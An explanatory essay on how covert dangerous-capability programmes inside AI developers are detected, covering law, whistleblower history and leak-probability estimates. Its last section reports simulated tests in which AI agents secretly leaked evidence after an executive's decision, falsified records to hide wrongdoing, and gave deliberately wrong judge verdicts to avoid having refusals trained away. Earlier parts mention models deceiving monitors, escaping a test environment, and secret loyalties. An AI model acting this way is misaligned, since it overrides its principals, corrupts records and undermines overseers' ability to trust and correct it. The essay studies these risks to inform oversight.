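# How secret dangerous-capability programmes inside AI developers are found, stopped and kept stopped

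## What counts as a covert capability programme

A covert capability programme is work inside an artificial-intelligence (AI) developer that builds or strengthens a dangerous capability and is deliberately hidden from a person or body entitled to know about it. These developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding agents. They use new models internally, often for months, before releasing them, and some models are never released. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), abilities useful for cyberattacks and for designing biological weapons appear first in these internal models, where legislators and outside auditors cannot see them.

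Dealing with a covert capability programme means recognising it, finding it, testing the suspicion, pressing the people responsible to stop, giving them reason to believe that stopping will not ruin them, dismantling the programme, and keeping it from starting again. Most experience with these tasks comes from secret state and company programmes unrelated to AI. Recognising a covert programme is hard because AI companies keep a great deal secret for ordinary reasons. They guard their methods from rivals, and they bring out dangerous abilities in their own models to learn how to block those abilities.

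Work counts as a covert capability programme only if it builds a dangerous capability, an overseer is entitled to know about it, and someone is deliberately hiding it.

The danger test mainly concerns weapons-relevant capability, meaning that a model or tool gives substantial help in making or using biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI developers, defines the related term "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. This wording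 seems to exclude hacking tools that people steer themselves, so the legal category is narrower than the everyday one.

An overseer has a right to know what a company is training, under a statute, a contract, the company's own rules or a treaty. The overseer might be a regulator, a board of directors, an internal safety body or another state. Journalists, competitors and most employees would also like to know, but they have no such right.

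People can hide a programme on purpose by making a false statement, leaving a gap in a required declaration, or booking its computing time to a different project. A project that nobody thought to mention is a compliance failure. At first, outsiders cannot tell the two apart.

### Computing terms

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the computing used in a training run is measured by its total FLOP. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) that would have the same computing power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) assumes that an H100 can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and that developers get about 40 per cent of that in practice.

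*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out around half of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP. Eight such chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so they would take just under two days to reach 10²¹. The threshold in SB 53 is 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred thousand times more. Reaching it would take the same eight chips almost 500 years, and 100,000 chips about two weeks. Hidden work may therefore fit into a single rack if the aim is to test an idea, or fill a data centre if the aim is to train a leading model from scratch.

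Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. They are stored as a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model. A little further training can add abilities or remove the model's refusals.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that it can be temporary or permanent. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it publicly. AI Frontiers argues that companies have a commercial reason to prolong this stage, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner if competitors cannot use it.

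### Who hides the work, and from whom

When a company's leaders hide work from the state, the overseer is a regulator. The leaders decide what the company declares and can shape the internal records, so an investigator has to treat those records with suspicion. The company's directors may know about the hidden work or be among the people deceived.

A team can also hide work from its own leaders, for example by running unapproved training on the company's chips. The overseers are then executives, the board and the internal safety staff, who can search much more easily because they control the building, the logs and the payroll. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted, describes what such oversight might look like. A board committee oversees how the company manages its most serious risks, and an executive who does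 not also run research or products monitors the work.

In the remaining arrangement, a state and a firm hide work from other states. The domestic authorities may know everything, and secrecy law may forbid the staff to talk. Scher describes the extreme form as a secret Manhattan Project, with data centres whose existence foreign inspectors do not suspect. But another state is an overseer only if an agreement gives it a right to know, and Scher works from a proposed treaty on halting advanced AI. Without such an agreement, a rival government has no more right than a journalist to know what an American or Chinese laboratory is doing.

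One arrangement can turn into another, as when leaders discover a team's secret project and decide to keep quiet about it. Scher's catalogue of ways to verify compliance separates methods for finding covert projects from methods for monitoring declared organisations. A hidden project inside a well-known AI company calls for both, because the company has declared itself but not the project.

### What the law entitles overseers to know

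California's rules on internal models are more explicit. SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of that risk they have made.

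Amendments to the bill made the summaries confidential and removed risk assessments for internal models from public disclosure, according to a California Assembly staff analysis. The law requires a public transparency report only when a company deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party, so a model kept inside the company does not require one.

In California, a single state office is the only outsider entitled to information about most internal models. It receives conclusions about risk, but no inventory of models or projects to check them against. The state's law also covers only models trained on broad data for general use, so it would not cover a small specialised program for designing toxins, however dangerous. The law's safeguards against concealment are a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (with an exception for reasonable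 statements made in good faith), civil penalties, and protection for employees who report.

European rules require more disclosure. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, says that providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to notify the EU's AI Office without delay since August 2025, with full enforcement a year later. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary way of demonstrating compliance, must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if they supply an interim version. The report must describe how they have used the model, including in developing other models, and how they intend to develop it over the next six months. They may redact only what national security law requires them to.

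Pistillo treats it as an open question whether the AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. The Act applies to providers "putting into service" an AI system, and it defines that phrase to include supply "for own use in the Union". The European Commission's guidelines also list use for internal processes among their examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market. But the Act exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo reconciles these points by arguing that the Act can apply to internal deployment unless the model serves scientific research alone, while work before internal deployment arguably falls outside it.

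If that reading holds, the Act would not require a team to tell the AI Office about a weapons-relevant model that it trained and tested but never put to use. A definition based on entitlement to information may therefore miss the most secret work, because no regulator had a right to hear about it. AI Frontiers concludes that the US government should require companies to disclose their most capable internal systems. That seems the right fix. Calling the work covert when no such duty exists would accuse people of evading an obligation they did not have, and would make it harder to distinguish the cases where somebody did lie to a regulator.

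### Why defensive and offensive work look alike

The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, defines prohibited work by its purpose. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may grow a strain of anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The treaty also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

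In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects that were close to this line. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had built a small germ-production plant from commercially available equipment to learn whether someone else could do so unnoticed. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to reproduce a genetically modified Russian strain of anthrax to check whether the American vaccine still worked against it. Officials called the work defensive, and each project did address a sensible defensive question, but critics thought that building the bomb broke the treaty regardless of its purpose. The United States had also left the projects out of the biodefence declarations that treaty members exchange each year.

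If foreign inspectors had found the bomb, they could not have told from the object why it was built. Declarations compensate for this weakness in a purpose test. A state that reports its defensive work in advance gives others something to check, whereas hiding the work invites the worst interpretation even when the purpose is honest. For the same reason, none of the three tests for a covert capability programme depends on motive. A developer that secretly builds a bioweapons model "for defence" and lies to its regulator about it has a covert programme.

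Purpose is even harder to judge with AI. The treaty's phrase about quantities gives inspectors at least one physical clue, because an arsenal needs far more anthrax than vaccine research does. With AI, one copy of a model's weights is enough for either purpose. The remaining evidence is who has access to the weights, how long the developer keeps the dangerous version, and whether the findings reach the staff who build the safeguards.

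### Hard cases

Authorised testing is the everyday counterpart of biodefence. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* asks signatories to compare a model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when its abilities are "fully elicited", meaning that testers have tried to get the most dangerous performance out of it. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI, like other companies, deliberately reduced the cyber safeguards on two models inside a test environment. During such a test, the company has something close to a cyber weapon. The work meets the test for danger, but it is not covert as long as the testers tell their overseers what they did and found. It would become covert if somebody kept the version with reduced safeguards for another use and left that out of the report.

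AI agents can also do dangerous things that nobody ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in a breach that Axios and others reported. No person was hiding a programme in that case. Managers who covered up such an event would be concealing an incident, which is a serious wrong but different from running a covert programme.

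Unreleased models are what outsiders most often mistake for covert programmes. In August 2026 Anthropic's own risk report described an internal "Model 2", apparently stronger than its best public system. Staff used it heavily for coding, running agents and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had volunteered that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework. The article also quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". These models were not covert, because the companies disclosed them. The disclosures do not prove that the companies announced everything,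 since one team could secretly train a disclosed model further.

Classified government work is secret from nearly everyone, but it isn't necessarily covert, because the people entitled to oversee it may know about it. OpenAI publicly announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported, and officials with the right clearance can presumably learn what happens on them. Google's deal with the Pentagon surprised and enraged some employees, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Their anger may have been justified, but they were not overseers, so keeping the deal from them did not make it covert. The law also limits who is entitled to know. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a company building a cyber weapon for a federal agency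 might not have to report anything about it to California. The contract would become covert if the agency and the company hid it from legislators with a right to oversee it, or from a treaty partner with a right to a declaration.

One unusual case is a model whose makers have secretly trained it to serve one person. Davidson and colleagues call this a secret loyalty. The model appears to work for the institution that uses it but reliably and flexibly pursues someone else's interests, unlike a backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour only on a few chosen inputs. They think an executive at a leading AI project is the most likely person to create one, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign power might also try. The board and the customers may know about the model without knowing whom it serves. If the model also has dangerous capabilities, it meets all three tests, but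 an inspector looking for an undeclared model would miss it.

In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged that nobody could easily train a hidden loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because the training took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was basic. They expected this to become easier as AI systems took over AI research. A chief executive could then have the systems do the work without any human colleague, and each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next. How close this is remains disputed, but Axios reported that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report noted signs of acceleration in models' ability to do research and development by themselves.

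Davidson and colleagues treat exclusive access as a separate danger, in which a few people have sole use of AI capabilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion or cyber offence that would help them seize power. Such access need not be secret. A company may restrict its strongest model to a handful of staff for security reasons, perhaps good ones, and tell its board and its regulator. It becomes a covert programme when the people with access conceal from an overseer that they have it, or what they are building with it.

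### The public record

In November 2026 Axios reported on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, drawing on more than two dozen sources. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, many employees believed the models were too powerful to release safely, and the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to keep training new ones. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* says that some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that in some tests staff had found them difficult or impossible to control. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe"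 and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company; it had also delayed training a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

The report describes secrecy about dangerous systems, which may well meet the danger test, but it doesn't meet the other two tests for a covert programme. Executives took part in the argument inside the companies, or at least knew about it, and the published accounts contain no allegation that anyone hid the models from a regulator or a board. Most of the deception described is by the models, against the people monitoring them. That is alarming for other reasons, but it is a different problem from a manager misleading a regulator.

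An outsider also cannot settle the matter by checking what the companies told the state, because their summaries to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential. The Axios report is therefore compatible with either full compliance or a breach. An internal assessment of a serious weapons risk that the company knew about and left out of its summary might settle it, as might an instruction to staff to hide a project from the safety team.

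Neither these accounts nor the disclosures that Anthropic and OpenAI made over the summer of 2026 establish that any AI company has a covert weapons programme. This is only weak evidence that no such programme exists, because outsiders have a right to see little of what happens to internal models.

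## Reports from insiders

People working on a secret project are the most likely source of evidence about it, because they know which model the team trained and what the company told the regulator, and an outsider may be unable to see either. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert AI projects. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count whistleblower programmes among six largely independent ways for states to check compliance, and note that these programmes need no new technology. They are less sure how well the programmes would work, since that depends on how many people know about the deception and how loyal they are.

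### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a state organisation whose main purpose was to develop germ weapons for the armed forces. Officially it developed vaccines, antibiotics and other civilian products, and it did make some of these. Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that it had about 30,000 staff. Employees learned only what their own task required, and the organisation had different cover stories for different levels of clearance.

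Western governments suspected the Soviet Union of running a secret biological weapons programme long before they had a witness. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether to believe them. Satellite photographs of laboratories could not settle the question, because a plant for growing vaccine strains looks much like one for growing weapons.

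In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He described a network of institutes working on weapons under civilian cover, including antibiotic-resistant strains of plague. David Kelly, a microbiologist from the British defence laboratory at Porton Down, helped question him and could judge whether the technical details made sense.

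Britain and the United States kept the matter private, partly because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader. Their ambassadors in Moscow protested jointly in May 1990, and Margaret Thatcher and George Bush each raised the programme with Gorbachev within weeks. Soviet officials denied it but agreed to a visit. In January 1991 American and British specialists toured four Biopreparat institutes, which Alibek and his colleagues had spent months preparing for the visit. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, an employee nevertheless let slip to Kelly that the laboratory was working with smallpox.

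Alibek and other Soviet officials inspected American sites in December 1991. He had believed the United States had a secret programme too, but he saw no sign of one. He left Biopreparat and moved to the United States in 1992, where he described a Soviet programme larger than Pasechnik had known.

By then Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, had acknowledged that the country had broken the treaty. He did so early in 1992, banned the work by decree in April, and told a newspaper in May that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on what became known as the trilateral process, under which each could visit the others' non-military biological sites and later their military ones. American and British teams visited non-military sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited American and British sites, including some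 belonging to the drug company Pfizer. The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s. The military institutes at Sergiev Posad, Kirov and Yekaterinburg (the former Sverdlovsk) have never let in Western inspectors.

It is hard to say how much of this was Pasechnik's doing. Without him, London and Washington would have had little evidence to put to Gorbachev. But the programme had run for some sixteen years before he left, and the admission came only after the Soviet state had collapsed and a new president had less reason to defend its secrets. The sites that the defectors could help open also depended on where they had worked. Both came from Biopreparat, and the visits reached its institutes, but the Ministry of Defence's own laboratories stayed closed.

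### Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985. He smuggled in a camera, photographed the underground plant where Israel separated plutonium for weapons, and took the pictures to *The Sunday Times* in London. The newspaper had nuclear physicists check his account and published it on 5 October 1986. The physicists estimated that Israel had 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had assumed.

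Israeli agents had already seized him. A woman working for Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, had persuaded him to travel from London to Rome, where agents drugged him and shipped him to Israel. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel kept the weapons and neither confirmed nor denied having them.

Vanunu's evidence was arguably better than Pasechnik's, because he had photographs. But Israel had never joined the treaty that bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, so inspectors had no right to demand entry, and the United States, the one government with real influence over Israel, did not want a confrontation. Vanunu had also told the public, which could do very little, whereas Chang Hsien-yi had told the CIA, and Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence. Chang's reports helped to end Taiwan's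 nuclear weapons programme in 1988.

### How likely is it that somebody talks?

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to put a number on this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). Suppose that N people know a secret, that they keep it for t years, and that each has a small chance p of exposing it in any one year. The expected number of leaks is N × p × t. If people act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

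1 − exp(−Npt).

Grimes's formula is slightly more complicated but gives nearly the same answers for these values. He estimated p from three secrets that came out: the National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic evidence at the FBI. His most cautious estimate was about four in a million.

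| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure at p = 0.000004 | Yearly rate p needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.0028 (1 person in 360) |
| 5,000 | 5 | about 10% | 0.000028 (1 in 36,000) |
| 30,000 | 16 | about 85% | 0.0000014 (1 in 690,000) |

The last row is roughly Biopreparat before Pasechnik left. The model's answer is consistent with what happened, but one case can't confirm it.

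The estimate of p is questionable for several reasons. It rests on only three cases, all of them secrets that somebody exposed. The sample leaves out secrets that people kept, so the estimate is too high in that respect. Counting everyone at the NSA, around 30,000 people, as party to the secret pushes it down. If only 300 of them knew, the rate among those 300 would be a hundred times higher. The cases also give very different rates. For the FBI, Grimes counted about 500 people over six years, which makes one exposure in 3,000 person-years, a rate some 80 times his cautious figure.

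The assumption that insiders act independently also looks weak. People in a secret project share a boss, a payroll and often a belief that the work is necessary, so they tend to stay silent together. One departure may set off several more.

For AI the first row matters most, because 50 people is a plausible size for a hidden team. For an even chance of exposure within five years, p would have to be about 700 times Grimes's figure. For a 90 per cent chance, it would have to be about one in 110 per year. AI staff are unusually outspoken, which makes such rates less implausible. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2024 asking for a right to warn the public about AI. If they came from a pool of 5,000 people, an invented but not absurd number, about one in 385 signed in a single year. But signing a letter of general complaint is much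 easier than handing over the details of a secret project, and a manager picking 50 people for such a project would leave out the likely signatories.

The people running the programme mostly control how many people know about it. An overseer can do more to raise p, the chance that each person who knows will report it, by making reporting safer and more worthwhile.

### A safe channel and a competent recipient

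A reporter first needs a way to send information without the employer seeing it, so company laptops and chat systems are poor choices. An internal hotline may be the fastest route when a team is deceiving its own leaders, but when the leaders are hiding the work, it may deliver the report to them. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, update the reporter monthly and brief officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director whom a report accuses does not receive the briefing on it.

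The EU's AI Office has run an external reporting channel since November 2025. Its online tool encrypts reports, accepts them in any official EU language, and lets officials ask anonymous sources follow-up questions, which is important because a first report is rarely complete. Anonymity offers less protection in a small team, because a detailed account of a meeting that six people attended narrows the search for the source to those six.

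Somebody at the other end has to understand the report. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, a former CIA officer, argues that intelligence officers will miss valuable information about AI because they don't recognise the vocabulary. He wants all of them to have basic training, with experts at headquarters for the rest. The same problem would face a police officer or a legislator's assistant who heard that a team had "fine-tuned out the refusals" of a model. (It means that the team had trained the model to stop declining dangerous requests.)

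The recipient must also catch false reports. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball falsely claimed that his country had mobile germ-weapons laboratories, and the United States used his story to argue for invading Iraq in 2003. Mulligan expects AI to make fabrication easier, since people with little skill can now produce plausible organisation charts, documents and photographs. A regulator would need to check a tip against evidence that the source does not control, such as computing logs or a second employee's account.

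Someone who receives an insider's report can do little with technical skill alone. They also need the authority to demand documents, enter a building or preserve a set of model weights. Journalists lack that authority and usually have no way to protect dangerous technical details, but they remain the obvious people to tell when every official recipient has failed.

### Protection from retaliation

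OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign in 2024. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and released former employees from such terms. It later published a policy on raising concerns, which tells staff they may go to regulators. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised anonymous internal reporting of breaches and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

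These policies are better than the terms they replaced, but a company running a covert programme is already breaking its own rules, so its staff need protection that a court will enforce.

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager able to investigate. The report must concern a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues object that the law's definition of catastrophic risk makes the second condition too hard to meet. The law's limited coverage may be a bigger obstacle to reporting a covert programme, because it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Many engineers on a hidden training run would fall outside that group. They would have to rely on California's general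 labour law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It applies to employees, former staff, contractors and job applicants, and can protect someone who goes to the press after the authorities have failed to act.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties, is still a bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as pending on 5 November 2026, after Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked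 attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June. By late July the defence bill had stalled too, after a 50–46 vote failed to open debate (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). If neither route succeeds before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the standalone bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats, after November's elections, hold majorities in both chambers.

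The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that they are reporting a breach of federal law, a security weakness or a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. A dismissed employee would need to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several holes in it:

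- A report of danger counts only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond", so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response.
- Reports of breaches of state law are outside its scope, and most American rules on frontier AI are state law.
- Staff of outside testing organisations may have no protection, although they are well placed to notice that a company has misreported its results.
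- It does not clearly cover lost equity, and it does nothing for a foreign employee whose visa depends on the job.

Details like these can decide whether a law works. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected people who reported fraud at listed companies, but Gitau and colleagues note that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints. Many were dismissed because the complainant worked for a subsidiary, and Congress had to amend the law.

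Proving retaliation is difficult even under a good statute. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and an outsider can't tell who is right. Anonymity may not help much either. *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks*, which the senator's office published in July 2026, includes a letter relaying an allegation that Meta dismissed two anonymous witnesses after they cooperated with a Senate committee.

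### Rewards and the duty to act

Protection at best leaves a whistleblower no worse off. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, also pays people who bring it original information. They receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects if the sanctions exceed $1 million. Scher says the programme has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 and proposes it as a model for AI. The SEC also forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to obstruct reports, and whistleblowers can stay anonymous by acting through a lawyer.

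An insider at an AI developer can already seek an SEC award if the concealment misled investors. Otherwise no such reward exists, and copying the SEC's 10 to 30 per cent share into AI law would not be enough. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the largest award would be $300,000 per violation, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo put at risk. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, and an SEC-style share of that would be €60 million to €180 million, but the EU does not pay informants. A reward for AI reports would therefore need either fines much larger than SB 53's or a fixed payment that does not depend on fines.

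Rewards attract weak and invented claims, and offering a share of the fine can tempt an insider to delay reporting until the violation has grown. Money may also matter less in AI than in finance. Mulligan thinks many potential sources are conflicted about their work, and that some care more about the danger of AI than about loyalty to a country or firm. For people inside a state programme, personal safety may matter more than money, and Scher suggests offering them and their families asylum.

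An insider's report does not help if the recipient ignores it. Peter Buxtun, an employee of the US Public Health Service, objected to the Tuskegee study through official channels in 1966 and again in 1968, but his superiors continued the study. It ended in 1972, after he had given the story to a journalist. More recently, according to a *New York Times* report that Lau and colleagues recount, staff at OpenAI warned that the company was not supervising its model tests closely enough, and executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases.

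A duty to act sets deadlines for the recipient. Under the EU directive, an authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the reporter what it has done within three months, or six if the case justifies it. SB 53 requires monthly updates inside companies for the same purpose, but a developer could comply by sending updates with little substance. A better rule would require the recipient to record a decision and its reasons, and allow a second body to review them.

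Leaders can also require staff to report. In 1973 James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's legal charter, past or present. The replies filled nearly 700 pages, which became known as the "family jewels" and helped prompt congressional investigations once the press learned of them. Scher proposes something similar for AI companies, in which five or more employees from different divisions would periodically sign a statement that no prohibited research is under way. An employee who knows otherwise must either speak up or sign a false statement, which is harder than keeping quiet. An inspector can later interview the signatories about their statements.

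### Dangerous work that is lawful or classified

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law, but some of the most worrying AI work is legal. If Pistillo is right that the EU's AI Act does not cover a model before its developer puts it into use, a researcher who reported a weapons-relevant model at that stage might not be reporting a breach. The EU's whistleblower directive still protects people who mistakenly believe they are reporting a breach, if they have reasonable grounds, but few would want to risk their careers by relying on that.

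The US Senate bill's "substantial and specific danger" test would close much of this gap, because it applies even when no law has been broken. Federal employees have had a similar protection for decades. The bill would extend it to the people who build frontier models, though the weakness about an "appropriate" response would remain.

State protections could shrink. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a package before the House of Representatives that would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models. A sponsor's office says the package would move frontier safety rules from California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. It is unclear whether SB 53's employee protections would survive. The draft has its own whistleblower provisions, but they would need to pass at the same time as the rest.

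The rules for reporting classified work are separate and much narrower. Someone with a security clearance can generally take a complaint to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but giving the same facts to California's attorney general or a newspaper may be a crime. The EU directive likewise leaves national rules on classified information in place. The government therefore controls every lawful route for reporting its own programme. Those routes can work when an agency has deceived its own inspector general, but if the whole government has decided to deceive a treaty partner, the insider is in Pasechnik's position, and the only effective report may be an illegal one to a foreign power.

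### AI agents as reporters

Automation reduces the number of people who have to know about a secret project. If AI systems do most of the research, ten people might run what once took hundreds. At Grimes's cautious rate, the chance that one of ten exposes the project within three years is about 0.01 per cent. For that chance to reach 50 per cent, one person in 43 would have to talk each year. But the AI agents would read the code, the messages and the test results, and they might be able to report what they see.

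Some AI models already try to report safety concerns in simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested models from six developers in invented workplaces and looked for harmful behaviour. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes the scenario closest to a covert programme. Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, worked as an assistant on a fictional safety team at Anthropic, with access to messages, calendars and research files. Its instructions included "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Atlas found evidence that a forthcoming model had failed a safety test and took it to a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Atlas told him it respected the decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers.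 When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny, coached her on whistleblowing and helped her leak it.

All of this happened in test scenarios, not at a real company. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can arrange such scenarios to produce a particular outcome, and that Anthropic has an incentive to make AI look dangerous. His first point is fair. Lynch and colleagues say they deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found them. The result is evidence that a current model can behave this way, but it is little evidence of how often one would.

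Another of their scenarios shows that an agent can be an unreliable witness. GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and had moved $35,000 to his own account. In one run, it worked out what he had done, told the company's lawyer, and warned investors after he ordered it to stop. In 13 of 20 runs, it altered or created company records in ways that could hide evidence against him. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. A manager who wanted to hide something could run a few such trials and pick the model that helped.

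The case for letting AI systems report secret programmes is strongest where no person is left to report them. AI systems can read far more than a human auditor, and they don't need a job to pay a mortgage or keep a visa. A manager running a secret programme who knew that any agent might report it would have to do more of the work without them, or spend time and computing power making the agents compliant.

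The first problem is that an agent may make mistakes. It sees only fragments of a company's records, so it may take an authorised test of dangerous capabilities for a secret weapons project, which looks similar. If it wrongly reported one session in 100,000, a company running ten million sessions a day would generate 100 false reports daily, and an overseer would soon stop reading them. Outsiders could also plant documents to provoke a report.

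Accountability is another concern. Nobody told Atlas to leak, and Jenny acted largely on information it had given her. An AI that learns to deceive its managers for a good cause could also use that skill for other ends. Lynch told the Bureau that an AI that overrides people for ethical reasons today might later do so for selfish ones.

A third difficulty is that an agent may slant its reports to get the result it wants, and an overseer cannot use reports that change with their consequences. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to judge whether another model had followed instructions, in cases where that model had plainly refused on moral grounds. When Claude Opus 4.8 learned that a truthful verdict would help to train such refusals away, it gave the wrong verdict in 74 per cent of calls. When the consequences were reversed, it did so in 3 per cent.

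Current rules are against independent reporting by AI models. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids them to act as enforcers of law or morality and names whistleblowing as an example. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells it to raise concerns or decline to continue. Both seem right for a model acting on its own initiative, but they leave open whether an overseer could authorise a model to report.

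Under such an arrangement, the agent would send a flag and the supporting records to a named human recipient, such as a board committee or a regulator, and do nothing further. The labelling experiments offer some support for giving models a permitted alternative to deciding for themselves. When the researchers let the judges decline to give a verdict, Opus 4.8's wrong answers fell to 17 per cent, which is still too many to rely on its verdicts alone. The agent's flag would therefore be a reason for people to examine the records and decide what they meant.

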